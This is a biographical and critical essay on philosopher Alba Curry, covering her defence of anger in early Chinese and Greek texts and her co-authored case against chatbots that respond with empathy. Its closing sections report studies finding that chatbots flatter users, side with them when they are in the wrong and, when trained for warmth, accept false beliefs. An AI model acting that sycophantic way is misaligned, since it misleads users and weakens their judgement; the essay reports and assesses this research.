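# Alba Curry, philosopher of emotion at the University of Leeds

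## Education, academic post and the route into language technology

Alba Curry (full name Alba Antonia Cercas Curry) is a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Leeds. She works on anger, chiefly in texts from early China and ancient Greece, and since December 2022 she has also written papers with computer scientists about machines and human emotion. Philosophy is relevant to this work because philosophers have long debated what counts as anger and when anger makes sense. Engineers have to settle both questions, if only by default, when they build software that labels people's emotions, predicts them or replies to them.

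Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse or produce human language. A large language model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, learns from very large amounts of text how to produce language. Emotion analysis is the group of NLP tasks that identify specific emotions, such as anger or joy, in language. Most of Curry's joint papers deal with emotion analysis or with the emotions that large language models ascribe to people. The earliest is about whether a chatbot should respond to feelings with empathy at all.

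In her April 2023 curriculum vitae, Curry listed early Chinese and ancient Greek philosophy as her areas of specialisation. She put AI ethics last among five "areas of competence", a heading academics usually use for subjects they can teach but do not mainly research.

### From Glasgow to Riverside

Curry took joint honours in philosophy and in arts and media informatics at the University of Glasgow, finishing in 2012. On her University of Leeds staff profile, *Dr Alba Curry*, she describes this as a degree in digital humanities (roughly, computing for arts subjects). She guesses that her interest in AI comes from that background, when she was a philosopher who expected to design video games. In the acknowledgements to her doctoral dissertation, *An Apologia for Anger With Reference to Early China and Ancient Greece* (2022), she credits two of her Glasgow teachers, Michael Brady and Richard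 King, with her pursuit of Chinese philosophy and the emotions. Brady wrote *Emotional Insight*, a book on what emotions contribute to knowledge.

She spent the winter of 2012 to 2013 as an e-learning and new media assistant at the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty organisation. She then moved to Shanghai, where she took an MA in Chinese philosophy at Fudan University in 2016. Her native languages are English and Spanish, and she also reads Classical Greek, Classical Chinese, Japanese and Mandarin. Most people would need several of these languages to do her kind of comparative work.

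Curry then took a doctorate in comparative literature, on a philosophy track, at the University of California, Riverside. Curry dates it from September 2016 to June 2022, but the dissertation's title page is dated September 2022. The department suits the dissertation, which draws on epic poetry and drama as well as on Aristotle and the Confucian philosopher Mencius to defend anger as an emotion that can reveal what is wrong in a society.

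Lisa Raphals supervised Curry's dissertation and chaired its committee. Curry thanks her for asking at the start whether she was ready to spend years thinking and writing about anger. Another committee member, the philosopher Myisha Cherry, works on anger at racial injustice. In *The Case for Rage* (2021) Cherry defends what she calls Lordean anger, after the poet Audre Lorde. Elsewhere she defines anger as a judgment that one has been wronged, with the aim of levelling the wrongdoer's status with one's own and changing the social structures that support a false superiority. Neither this definition nor Curry's own includes payback, so Cherry's presence on the committee matters for the substance of the dissertation. The remaining members were Johannes Endres, Denver Graninger and Perry Link. Curry, who has written a good deal about anger as a way of teaching, writes that after Link's comments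 she will never argue that anger is essential for teaching.

She wrote most of the dissertation during the COVID-19 lockdowns. In the same period she reported on two online seminar series for Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies, one on body and mind and the other on how to compare ancient cultures, and she began to work on AI.

### The post at Leeds

Curry has been a lecturer in the School of Philosophy, Religion and History of Science at Leeds since 2022, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, still lists her in that post. Her staff profile lists one administrative responsibility, Assessment Lead, and membership of the university's Centre for Aesthetic, Moral and Political Philosophy and of the Emotion and Society Lab. She invites students who want to work on ancient China or Greece, the philosophy of emotions, or feminist and AI philosophy. Her teaching in her first year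 was more traditional, with two modules on aesthetics and the philosophy of art and one called "Visions of Humanity".

Her other writing includes a co-authored chapter on the Joker as a Daoist "wild card", another on female anger in Taylor Swift, a study of Aristotle on fear, and a forthcoming co-authored paper on whether there can be a feminist Brazilian philosophy.

### Consulting, a podcast and a talk in Milan

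Curry's first dated step towards AI was becoming a consultant for Ethical Intelligence Associates, an Edinburgh company, in January 2020, while she was still a doctoral student in California. On 10 August 2020 she gave a webinar for the company on "Anger and Emotion AI". Emotion AI is a loose name for technology that is supposed to recognise, imitate or respond to people's feelings.

The company also published a two-part article by her that year, "Affective Video Technology and the Ethics of Flawed Scientific Foundations". "Affective" is the field's usual word for technology that deals with emotion, and the title places the flaw in the science behind the product. In a footnote to her 2022 dissertation, Cercas Curry writes that research no longer supports the idea that emotions have physical "fingerprints", and refers the reader to *How Emotions Are Made*, by Lisa Feldman Barrett. She adds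 that if anything determines which emotion a person is having, it is the context rather than a bodily feeling, but she warns that this answer can easily slide into behaviourism, the view that talk of mental states is really talk of behaviour. If she is right about the fingerprints, software that infers emotions from faces on video has a basic scientific problem, apart from any concerns about privacy or consent. The footnote leaves some room for systems that have plenty of context, and text often provides more of it than a face does.

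In 2021 she started to appear on *Let's Chat Ethics*, a podcast about technology and ethics hosted by Amanda Cercas Curry and a friend, Oriana. Cercas Curry, an NLP researcher, later became Curry's most regular co-author. Curry and Ryan Harte, who also compares Chinese and Greek thought, were guests in a two-part conversation on how China's history and philosophy have shaped its AI policies. The episodes are dated 8 and 15 April, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast Let's Chat Ethics* in the directory My Podcast Data. The first covers the Opium Wars through to the AI race, and the second includes facial recognition and the "point system".

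She returned alone on 8 July to discuss emotion AI through Cordwainer Smith's science fiction story "Under Old Earth". The episode was about whether developers are aiming for a happiness that is "bland as honey and sickening in the end". The reading list included Barrett's book and Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*. In 2022 Curry published an article in *Neohelicon* that treats Smith's story as a critique of the goals of emotion AI, especially the idea that happiness is the absence of negative emotions. The same worry appears in nearly the same words in her first paper for an NLP audience. Much of the later argument against empathetic chatbots therefore came from literary criticism, as one might expect from a comparative literature student, and predates her first publication with a computer scientist.

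On 2 September 2021 she and Amanda Cercas Curry discussed a book by César Hidalgo on how people judge machines. Alba Curry describes herself as a co-host from July 2021 onwards, but the show's description names only Amanda and Oriana as hosts, so "regular contributor" may be more accurate. According to Metacast's listing for *Let's Chat Ethics*, in April 2023 Alba Curry began a planned monthly series, "The Philosopher's Takeover", to revisit earlier topics in more philosophical depth. She and her guest, Maddy Page, a doctoral student at Leeds, discussed how to value art made with AI. Metacast's list runs to March 2025 and includes no second instalment.

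In her dissertation, Cercas Curry thanks the podcast and her colleagues at Ethical Intelligence for letting her explore "the links between the ancient and the modern".

The earliest record of Curry's work on NLP is a talk she gave on 17 December 2021 at the Bocconi Institute for Data Science and Analytics in Milan, titled "From the Armchair to the Lab: Can Philosophy of Emotions help improve NLP datasets?" Datasets are a sensible place for a philosopher to start. To teach a system to recognise emotion, researchers commonly collect sentences and ask people to tag each one with an emotion from a fixed list. The list implies a theory of what the emotions are, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason, and the system can learn only the distinctions that the tags allow.

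A year later, in December 2022, Curry and Amanda Cercas Curry posted their first joint paper as a preprint. It appeared in the proceedings of a major NLP conference as *Computer says "No"* (2023). In it, they argue that designers should think much harder about whether and how a chatbot responds to its users' emotions.

### The collaborators

Amanda Cercas Curry came to the subject from engineering. She took her doctorate at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh under Verena Rieser. According to Bocconi University's page *Amanda Cercas Curry*, it was on detecting and mitigating abuse in dialogue systems, especially abuse of digital assistants with female personas. She also led the Heriot-Watt team to the final of Amazon's 2018 Alexa competition. She then became a postdoctoral researcher at MilaNLP, Bocconi's NLP group. Her way of working leaves an obvious opening for a philosopher. On her website,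 she says she draws on philosophy, sociolinguistics and psychology, with a strong influence from feminism, and tests ideas from these fields with NLP's empirical methods.

*Conversational AI's empathetic responses are 'deeply morally problematic', AHC philosopher argues*, a news item from the University of Leeds's arts faculty (AHC), places the chatbot paper within a wider collaboration with MilaNLP. The project is called PeNLP, which its members pronounce "Penelope", and aims to bring the philosophy of emotions together with NLP. (Penelope, the wife of Odysseus in Homer, is also one of the two subjects of a chapter in Alba Curry's dissertation.) *Penelope*, a short project page by Amanda Cercas Curry, adds psychology to these fields. There seems to be no public account of how the collaboration began. Both the university and Cercas Curry describe it as already under way, and the podcast episodes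 of 2021 are the earliest trace of Alba Curry and Cercas Curry working together.

Three later papers came out of the Bocconi group. Alba Curry wrote *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (2024), a review of 154 publications on the subject, with Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco (the lead author), Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy, who were all then at MilaNLP. Gavin Abercrombie joined them for *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), on gender stereotypes in the emotions that language models attribute to people. Susanna Paoli joined the original four for *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), on religion.

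The next paper, *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025), turned to race and skin tone. By then, Amanda Cercas Curry had moved to the CENTAI Institute and Plaza-del-Arco to Leiden University, while Alba Curry was still at Leeds. Mahammed Kamruzzaman was at the University of South Florida.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this work is Curry's own. In computer science the first author is normally whoever did most of the work, and Curry is first only on the chatbot paper. She is second on the survey, third on the gender and race papers and fourth on the religion paper. She describes her role with modest humour, saying on her University of Leeds profile that she "moonlights" as an expert on AI ethics, which usually means "playing Socrates in a roomful of computer programmers and neuroscientists". In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks confident people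 to define the thing they are confident about, and they generally find that they can't. The survey is somewhat like this. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues first examined how researchers in the field define its tasks, and in those 154 publications they found no consensus on scope, direction or methods.

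## Anger as a moral emotion in early Chinese and Greek texts

Curry's longest attempt to define an emotion is about anger. She calls her dissertation an "apologia", the Greek word for a defence speech. She argues that people who banish anger from politics miss what they could have learned from it, for instance that the justice system has broken down. She does not claim that anger is good in itself or that angry people are always right.

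### Why anger can be right or wrong

The defence starts from Cercas Curry's rejection of feeling theories of emotion. The psychologist and philosopher William James held one such theory, that an emotion is the awareness of a change in one's body, so we are sad because we cry rather than the reverse. But emotions are about something. A jealous person fears losing someone to a rival, and an angry person has a wrong in mind. People can also ask each other to justify their anger, whereas nobody has to justify a stomach ache. Some emotions, such as contempt, do not seem to come with a characteristic feeling.

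She is more sympathetic to cognitivism, a family of theories that connect emotions with beliefs and judgements. But she does not accept its strongest form, which holds that being afraid is just judging that something is dangerous. Such a judgement does not seem to be enough for fear, and the theory has trouble explaining the grip emotions have on people, or how animals can have them. She leaves open whether emotions are more like judgements or perceptions, since she needs only the claim that they present the world in some way and can get it wrong.

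She then separates four ways of criticising an emotion. It may be unfitting, like fear where there is no danger. It may be unreasonable, as when someone fears tsunamis because they believe tsunamis cause genetic mutations; the fear is fitting, since tsunamis are dangerous, but the reason for it is bad. It may be imprudent, as when a new minister shows anger to a bloodthirsty tyrant who deserves it. Or it may be morally objectionable because of how it presents its object. Schadenfreude, for example, presents another person's pain as funny.

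These distinctions help defend anger, because much of the case against it concerns its consequences. The minister's likely execution is a reason to hide his anger, but it does not show that the tyrant is innocent. In her historical chapters, however, she mostly uses the looser word "appropriate" for anger that a text presents with approval. Those chapters therefore show whom ancient authors allowed to be angry, and about what, but leave open whether the anger was fitting.

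### Does anger want payback?

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines anger as a painful impulse towards conspicuous revenge for an unjustified slight to oneself or one's friends. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum follows him in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She thinks the concept of anger includes the idea that it would be good for the wrongdoer to suffer, so she considers anger always morally problematic.

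Cercas Curry replies with texts from China before the Qin unification of 221 BCE. These early Chinese writers recognise self-regarding anger, which responds to a slight to oneself or one's status and often leads to violence. But most of them approve of other-regarding anger, which responds to a wrong that violates a community's shared values, often on someone else's behalf. A person with this kind of anger wants things to change and need not want anyone to suffer. If anger must include a desire for payback, then these writers were not writing about anger, and she thinks we would have to conclude that the ancient Chinese, as far as the surviving sources show, did not feel it. She finds this "too big a bullet to bite" and widens the definition instead. On her account, anger requires a perceived wrong and a desire for change, which may or may not be a desire for revenge.

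Curry makes the choice a little starker than it is. Her own chapters include many examples of Chinese anger that Nussbaum would recognise, such as a king who reaches for his sword when someone dares to oppose him. Nussbaum could say that the ancient Chinese felt anger but their philosophers admired something else. The usual word for anger, *nu*, counts against this reply because it covers both the sulking of a petty official whose advice the prince has rejected and the anger of a model king who goes to war to protect his people.

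But Cercas Curry warns that a word is not the same as a concept. *Nu* can also mean a force that propels action, as when a giant bird in the *Zhuangzi* rouses itself to fly. She treats *yuan*, which is often translated as "anger", as a separate emotion, closer to the bitterness of someone who cannot act against an injustice. So the shared word is decent evidence for a broad definition, but not proof.

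### What anger does, and whether something else could do it

On Cercas Curry's account, anger reveals values in three ways. The angry person learns that she perceives a wrong. The target learns what the angry person counts as right and wrong. Observers can see how the two relate to each other and to their society, for instance by noticing whose anger people take seriously. Anger also motivates, because it hurts and the angry person wants to put things right. Cercas Curry calls anger "didactic" when someone deliberately uses it to teach its target not to repeat the wrong.

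She doubts that other emotions can do all this. If her cat dies, she will grieve, but she will not expect strangers to grieve too. If she believes that a nosy neighbour killed the cat, her grief can turn into anger, which brings the thought that nobody should do such a thing. Contempt also has moral content, but it targets a person's whole character rather than an act. An envious person also wants the world to be different, but makes no claim about how everyone should behave.

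This is the basis for her replies to three philosophers who would restrain or replace anger. Nussbaum makes an exception for an emotion she calls Transition-Anger, which involves no concern for status or payback. People who feel it typically think that something is outrageous and that someone should do something about it. Cercas Curry thinks the word "someone" shows that this isn't anger proper, in which a person thinks "I have been wronged and I need to make it right!" Transition-Anger is supposed to provide the social benefits of anger without the painful experience that makes people act.

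The reply does not fit easily with her praise of other-regarding anger. A king who is angry at a neighbouring ruler for cruelty to that ruler's own people has not been wronged himself. He shares with her angry "I" the second half of the thought, that it falls to him to act. That may be all she needs, but it brings her closer to Nussbaum than the quotation suggests, and she concedes that other-regarding anger may be what Nussbaum means by Transition-Anger.

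Glen Pettigrove defends meekness, the virtue of being slow to anger and not wanting others to suffer. He allows that anger is sometimes justified but argues that morally angry people are prone to errors of judgement which meekness corrects. Cercas Curry answers that meekness cannot serve the functions she assigns to anger and that Pettigrove overlooks anger's personal, painful side. Her reply does not rebut his point about errors, and she says explicitly that anger is not always right. The two claims are compatible, since a man who rages over an imagined insult is wrong about the facts but still shows others what he cares about.

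Emily McRae draws on Indo-Tibetan thought to argue that people should "metabolise" anger, transforming it to free themselves and others from suffering. She is especially concerned about oppressed people, on whom any moral rule about anger places a heavy psychological burden. Cercas Curry objects that this again treats anger mainly as a source of harm. She adds that the anger which Chinese authors praise does not take arduous cultivation and is not reserved for exceptionally good people. Some of her evidence fits this claim less well, since Mencius, one of her main authors, has to persuade a king to enlarge his petty temper into a noble one.

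Curry admits that part of the dispute is verbal. Much of the disagreement about definitions would disappear if everyone agreed to call the emotion without the wish for revenge "indignation". The question would remain whether people fight injustice better when it feels painful and personal, or whether the pain mostly distorts their judgement. Readings of ancient texts can make the first answer plausible, but they cannot show how often real anger stays free of the wish for revenge.

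Cercas Curry also asks whether anger can ever produce "moral innovation", meaning a real change in a society's system of values. People get angry at what they already consider wrong, so anger might only enforce tradition. Her example is a man in a patriarchal society who becomes angry when a woman disagrees with him about abortion. By that society's standards, the woman has overstepped and his anger is fitting. Cercas Curry answers that anger can produce moral innovation when it comes from the bottom up.

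This is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who never knew that stepping on people was wrong can learn it from an angry victim, but that explains how a value spreads, not how anyone first came to hold it. A defender could say that people get angry when they see that an old value, such as fairness, applies to a case that everyone had ignored. The sources do not help Curry much. She concludes that political anger in these texts serves to enforce tradition, unlike the disruptive kind that today's defenders of anger have in mind.

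### Teachers, kings and ministers in China

Mozi, a social thinker of the fifth century BCE who taught impartial care for everyone, seems a poor source for a defence of anger. He lists anger among six "partialities" that a would-be sage must discard, along with pleasure, joy, sorrow, love and (in the usual reconstruction of the passage) hate. On a mild reading, the sage only has to make these emotions impartial. Cercas Curry prefers the stricter reading, on which the sage must eliminate them, but also points out that Mozi himself gets angry.

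Mozi is angry with his disciple Geng Zhu, who protests that he is surely better than other men. Mozi asks whether he should urge on a thoroughbred horse or an ox if he were driving up a mountain. Geng Zhu chooses the horse because it is up to the task, and Mozi replies that he thinks Geng Zhu is up to the task too.

Anger like this can teach only if the teacher has authority and the pupil expects some discomfort and is capable of improving. Cercas Curry cannot say whether Mozi is angry or only pretending, and she allows that a convincing performance might work equally well. If so, the pupil only has to believe that the teacher is angry, and real anger is less necessary than a full defence of it would require.

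Mozi also uses other people's anger against them, as evidence of what they care about. He complains that gentlemen get angry if you call them rich when they are poor, but are pleased if you call them righteous when they are not.

Mencius, a follower of Confucius, thinks that anger is natural and sometimes appropriate. When King Xuan of Qi worries that he is too fond of courage to rule well, Mencius begs him to make his courage greater. Mencius considers it small courage to draw a sword on one man who has offended you. His model is King Wen, who in one burst of anger sent an army to stop an enemy's advance and brought peace to the whole people. Cercas Curry says that other-regarding anger always aims at change and not at punishment, yet she discusses this case under the heading of punitive war, and it is hard to see how a ruler could separate the two aims on a battlefield.

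Mencius thought people should direct anger only at those below them in the hierarchy. A minister who disagrees with his king makes a formal protest and, if the king ignores it, leaves. Mencius left Qi so slowly that he had to deny he was sulking. He said he had been hoping that the king would change his mind.

Mencius says a father should not teach his own son, because there should be no anger between them. Teaching means correcting, and a father whose corrections fail will lose his temper. The son will then notice that his father does not behave correctly either, and they will become estranged. Mencius says that in antiquity people taught one another's sons.

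Xunzi, a later Confucian who thought human nature was bad, is more worried about disorder. He condemns the sudden anger of brawlers, who forget their own safety, their families and their lord. He also says rulers should not punish in anger, because then whole clans suffer for one person's crime. He allows for anger in war, and he warns that subjects become angry with rulers who govern badly, which is the closest the Chinese chapters come to discussing people's anger at those who rule them.

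The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist collection, leaves the least room for anger. It casts doubt on the human judgements on which anger depends. One character, who lost a foot as a punishment, used to be furious when people laughed at him. After nineteen years with his teacher, he no longer notices that the foot is missing. Only brief, unforced anger remains acceptable, and Cercas Curry compares it to what we feel when we stub a toe. She doubts that we would even call it an emotion.

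### Who may be angry

In *Taking the Warp for the Weft*, Curry and Raphals (2022) examine anger and gender in the *Lienüzhuan* (*Biographies of Exemplary Women*), a collection traditionally attributed to the scholar Liu Xiang (77–6 BCE). They look at how women teach with anger or avoid it, how they handle others' anger, and how anger figures in stories about wicked women. They conclude that the collection offers an alternative to the view that anger is about payback and status.

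A chapter of the dissertation covers the same subject as the article. In it, Cercas Curry counts twenty-eight stories that explicitly mention anger. Men are the angry ones sixteen times and women twelve. In one story, the mother of an official called Juan Buyi asks him after work how many convictions he has overturned. She laughs, eats and talks if he has spared many people, but gets angry and refuses to eat if he has released nobody. Her son becomes strict but not cruel, and the narrator praises her for teaching with benevolence.

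The mother of Mencius, on the other hand, is praised for teaching "without anger", even though she once cut up her own weaving with a knife to frighten her son back to his studies. Cercas Curry explains the difference by the context of the praise, which comes at the end of the mother's story, when she is a widow and custom expects her to defer to her grown son.

Other women have to talk powerful men out of their anger. Duke Ping of Jin waits three years for a bow, fails to pierce a single layer of armour with it and decides to execute the bow maker. The bow maker's wife tells him that the materials are among the best in the world, so the problem must be his shooting. She then explains how to shoot, and he turns out to have blamed the wrong person. In these stories angry men can listen to reason, but nobody tries to reason with an angry woman.

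The good women are nearly always angry for the sake of a son, a husband or the public. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kate Manne, Cercas Curry says the authors treat women as "human givers" and men as human beings. This makes the evidence harder to use, because anger without payback may show what anger can be or how little these authors would let a woman demand for herself.

In the Greek texts that Cercas Curry studies, women have no legitimate anger of their own. Self-regarding anger is a social duty for Homer's heroes, who must defend their honour and their dependants. Women in the *Odyssey* can express *nemesis*, a kind of indignation at a breach of accepted standards, but they leave it to someone else to act. When Penelope's old servant admits hiding her son's departure from her and offers to die, Penelope prays to Athena. Penelope may also hate. She curses the worst of her suitors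 and calls him hateful, but Homer does not call her angry.

Cercas Curry finds no anger in Aeschylus's Clytemnestra either, although Clytemnestra murders her husband. Her method matters here because she mostly limits herself to passages that contain a word for anger, to avoid assuming that violence must come from it. Vanessa Friedman, a critic she cites, reads the same murder as an expression of female rage. Readers who think playwrights show emotions more often than they name them will probably side with Friedman.

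### Aristotle's advice to tyrants

Critics of anger take their definition of it from Aristotle, but he did not want people to stop being angry. He praises the person who is angry at the right things, with the right people and for the right length of time, and he thinks it slavish to put up with insults to oneself or one's family. Still, he defines anger narrowly, as a response to being treated as worthless, which was a serious injustice in a society built on honour.

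His political example is the fall of the tyrants of Athens. Hipparchus, the tyrant Hippias's brother, made advances to a young man called Harmodius, was refused, and then publicly humiliated Harmodius's sister. In 514 BCE Harmodius and his lover Aristogeiton killed Hipparchus. Hippias survived and ruled more harshly until the Spartans drove him out four years later. Cercas Curry is sceptical of some modern readers' celebration of anger as a destroyer of tyrannies, because an angry man wants to repay an insult and the fall of the regime, if it happens, is incidental.

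Cercas Curry values Aristotle's account for the use that a ruler can make of other people's anger. Aristotle advises tyrants who want to last to avoid every kind of insolence, to be especially careful with people who love honour, and never to use their power to obtain sex. He warns that angry assassins do not care whether they survive. Cercas Curry takes the lesson to be that citizens do not have to justify or suppress their anger for the sake of stability, because it becomes a problem only when the ruler is incompetent. A tyrant who follows the advice will also stay in power longer, which limits what the angry gain from it, but Aristotle adds that such a tyrant may end up only "half wicked".

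### Later work on spite, fear and esteem

Curry has since returned to several of these themes, according to the abstracts on PhilPeople. Her chapter on Taylor Swift, *I'm fine with my spite* (2024), places the singer in a long tradition of "mad women". Curry writes that Swift looks and sounds like the ideal of American femininity, yet does nothing better than revenge. Swift also openly enjoys payback, which Curry had earlier argued anger does not require.

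In her 2026 chapter on Aristotle, Curry treats fear much as she treated anger. Fear is a response to danger that depends on judgements about status, power and other people's attitudes, so a speaker can arouse it by giving an audience reasons. On her reading, Aristotle tells orators how to use fear but opposes manipulation and coercion, because he sees rhetoric as skill in providing grounds for conviction.

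In a forthcoming chapter on esteem, Curry returns to Mozi and argues that his followers wanted the state to recognise people publicly, so that status, authority and material rewards would go to those who contributed to the common good. Esteem in this sense is mainly an institution for coordinating behaviour, and how people feel about those who receive it is secondary.

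## The case against chatbots that respond with empathy

In *Dreary useless centuries of happiness* (2022), her article on Cordwainer Smith's story "Under Old Earth" (1966), Curry examines the story's rulers, the Instrumentality. They monitor everyone's feelings and calm, drug or alter anyone who is sad. One of them, Lord Sto Odin, notices that populations are falling and that people no longer care for their children. His colleague Lady Mmona assures him that humanity is happy, citing the rulers' checks by telepathy, robots and scanners.

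Curry thinks the rulers make two mistakes. First, they trust their instruments too much. A woman called Santuna no longer wants to live, but she looks happy whenever she thinks a monitor might be scanning her. Second, the rulers think happiness is the absence of grief, anger and fear. This excludes a larger kind of happiness, which depends on purpose and close relationships. Curry compares it to *eudaimonia*, the Greek idea of a flourishing life. Santuna eventually helps to bring back disease, risk and misery to make people happier.

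A story cannot show that real engineers share the Instrumentality's aims, and Curry says it would be unfair to attribute them to Rosalind Picard. Picard launched the field of affective computing in 1995 by arguing that people cannot think rationally without emotions and that computers should recognise and respond to them. One of her examples was a computer that detects when it is frustrating its user. Curry asks which frustrations we want technology to remove, what we would lose along with them and who gets to decide.

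She also leaves open whether machines could have feelings. Two robots in the story insist that they have none, yet one feels "the tug of adventure" and both later feel something like fear. Curry asks how we can be so sure that robots have no emotions if we lack direct access even to our own. A month later, she and Amanda Cercas Curry gave a much firmer answer.

### The argument of "Computer says 'No'"

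*Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022), a position paper with no experiment, argues against chatbots that respond to users with empathy. It mainly criticizes work by Ekaterina Svikhnushina and colleagues, who classified the questions a chatbot might ask to change how someone feels, for instance to strengthen their pride or reduce their anger.

Curry and Cercas Curry start from a definition of empathy as both understanding another person's emotion and sharing it. They say that no AI system can do either, so a sympathetic reply from a chatbot is only a performance. They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that a chatbot could identify emotions accurately, and ask what it should do next.

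Painful emotions are useful because they help people recognise what they value and move them to act, as Curry had argued about anger. Suppose your boss denies a colleague a deserved promotion because of their gender. You are angry at the injustice, and your anger may move you to write a letter of complaint or speak to HR. If a chatbot soothes you, you may never write the letter. Curry and Cercas Curry call this sort of technology an "emotional pacifier".

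Pleasant emotions can also be mistaken. Someone may be proud of a nephew for doing very well in maths when the nephew cheated, and a chatbot that joins in the celebration makes the mistake worse. Curry and Cercas Curry apply the four criticisms from Curry's dissertation to pleasant emotions as well as painful ones.

Reading the situation correctly is not enough to determine how to respond, because friends also consider your character. A friend who thinks you rarely stand up for yourself may encourage your anger. A friend who thinks you are arrogant may play down your pride, even when you have earned it. To do the same, a chatbot would have to assess your character and decide what kind of person you should be.

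Curry and Cercas Curry think a chatbot cannot make these judgements. It also cannot answer for the result, whereas a person who wrongly calms or inflames someone else is morally responsible for what follows. They conclude that "emotional regulation has no place in conversational AI".

In the abstract they make the milder claim that we must carefully consider whether and how to respond to users' emotions. Their argument supports this claim better than the stronger one. For example, they allow that a chatbot may do nothing wrong when it correctly strengthens somebody's pride in their fishing. If that is right, much of the objection concerns the risk of error, and the size of that risk depends on how chatbots behave.

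### What they take from the critics of empathy

Curry and Cercas Curry also cite three critics of human empathy. Jesse Prinz argues that empathy is easy to manipulate, for example in a trial, and that people feel more of it for those they perceive as belonging to their own race. Paul Bloom blames it for much inequality and cruelty and recommends a more distant "rational compassion". Fritz Breithaupt argues that people commit atrocities because their empathy succeeds, rather than because it fails. Curry and Cercas Curry conclude that designers should not assume empathy leads to good behaviour. They also worry about future uses of a system that can tell what causes people pain.

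These criticisms don't apply neatly to chatbots, because Prinz and Bloom mostly worry that people feel more empathy for some people than for others, and Curry and Cercas Curry deny that a chatbot feels empathy.

Bloom has since co-written a qualified defence of such systems, *In praise of empathic AI* (February 2024), with Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. They set aside whether AI can really be empathetic and suggest that people might benefit from feeling understood. In their informal trials, ChatGPT did not tire of expressing empathy, avoid strangers or favour one ethnic or religious group over another, though Curry's later work on stereotypes gives some reason to doubt its impartiality. They also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, such as exploiting one's partner, and say it is unclear whether AI has the moral discernment to avoid this. Curry and Cercas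 Curry had a similar concern.

### Identifying an emotion without feeling it

Psychologists commonly distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. You can tell that a toddler is furious about a broken biscuit without being furious yourself. Curry and Cercas Curry say in a footnote that people's ability to identify emotions in others builds at least partly on their own emotions. That may be true of people, but software that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may not need emotions to identify them.

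In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. Two of the tests are about what someone in a short story is feeling, and the other three are about how best to manage an emotion.

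Models' scores on tests of emotion management are less reassuring once you see what the tests reward. In one item, you have finished an important project and are very irritated because your boss complains that you neglected your other work. The scoring rewards acceptance and positive thoughts, such as remembering the client's praise, and penalises blaming other people. Test-takers don't have to work out whether the boss is unfair. A model can therefore get full marks by doing what Curry and Cercas Curry object to.

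A better check is to ask the person who had the emotion. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people who also reported what they had felt and why. Five strangers read each of 500 accounts and made their own guesses. The researchers then tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models matched or beat the human readers on some tasks, but they were weaker at recognising positive emotions and at explaining how the person had appraised the event. Some models also seemed to rely more on associations between situations and emotion words than on the person's reasons. A chatbot would need those reasons to judge whether an emotion is fitting.

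Unstated emotions are even harder for chatbots to recognize. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 items in Chinese and English. None scored above about 38% on hidden emotions in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior colleague asks whether the senior employee has specific suggestions. Most models thought the junior colleague felt hurt, but the right answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. This mistake is unfortunate from Curry's point of view, because a chatbot that mistakes resistance for hurt will probably offer comfort to someone who has an objection.

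Lv and colleagues also found that models good at identifying emotions did not always reply well. GPT-5 had the second-highest average for recognition and reasoning in both languages, but for conversation it came last of nine in Chinese and eighth in English. It tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then offer a list of solutions.

Newer models may well do better on all of this. Even the models in these studies correctly identified some emotions, so the claim that no AI system can do so was already too strong. However, none of the results shows that a model shares the emotions it identifies.

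### Flattery, warmth and the neutral reply

The best evidence for Curry and Cercas Curry's fears comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

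The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. After eight rounds of conversation, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

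Curry and Cercas Curry count guilt among the painful emotions that give people information. If a chatbot talks people out of guilt, they will have less reason to apologise, which would explain Cheng and colleagues' result. But the researchers measured judgements and intentions, not guilt. Flattery also differs from empathy, since a friend can say "I can see why you were angry" without adding that you were right to throw a plate.

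In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its content. Warm, human-sounding replies and neutral, machine-like ones affected people's judgements in much the same way when both endorsed what the person had done. This suggests that the harm comes from the approval, and that making chatbots sound colder would not help.

In practice, though, tone and content are hard to separate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly and then asked them factual and medical questions. The rate of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. The warm models were also more likely to accept a user's false beliefs. Three models trained to be "cold" did about as well as before, or better.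 The warm training included both validating language and expressions of empathy, so the experiment does not show which was responsible. The results do suggest that a company that trains a chatbot to sound kind may also make it more agreeable than intended.

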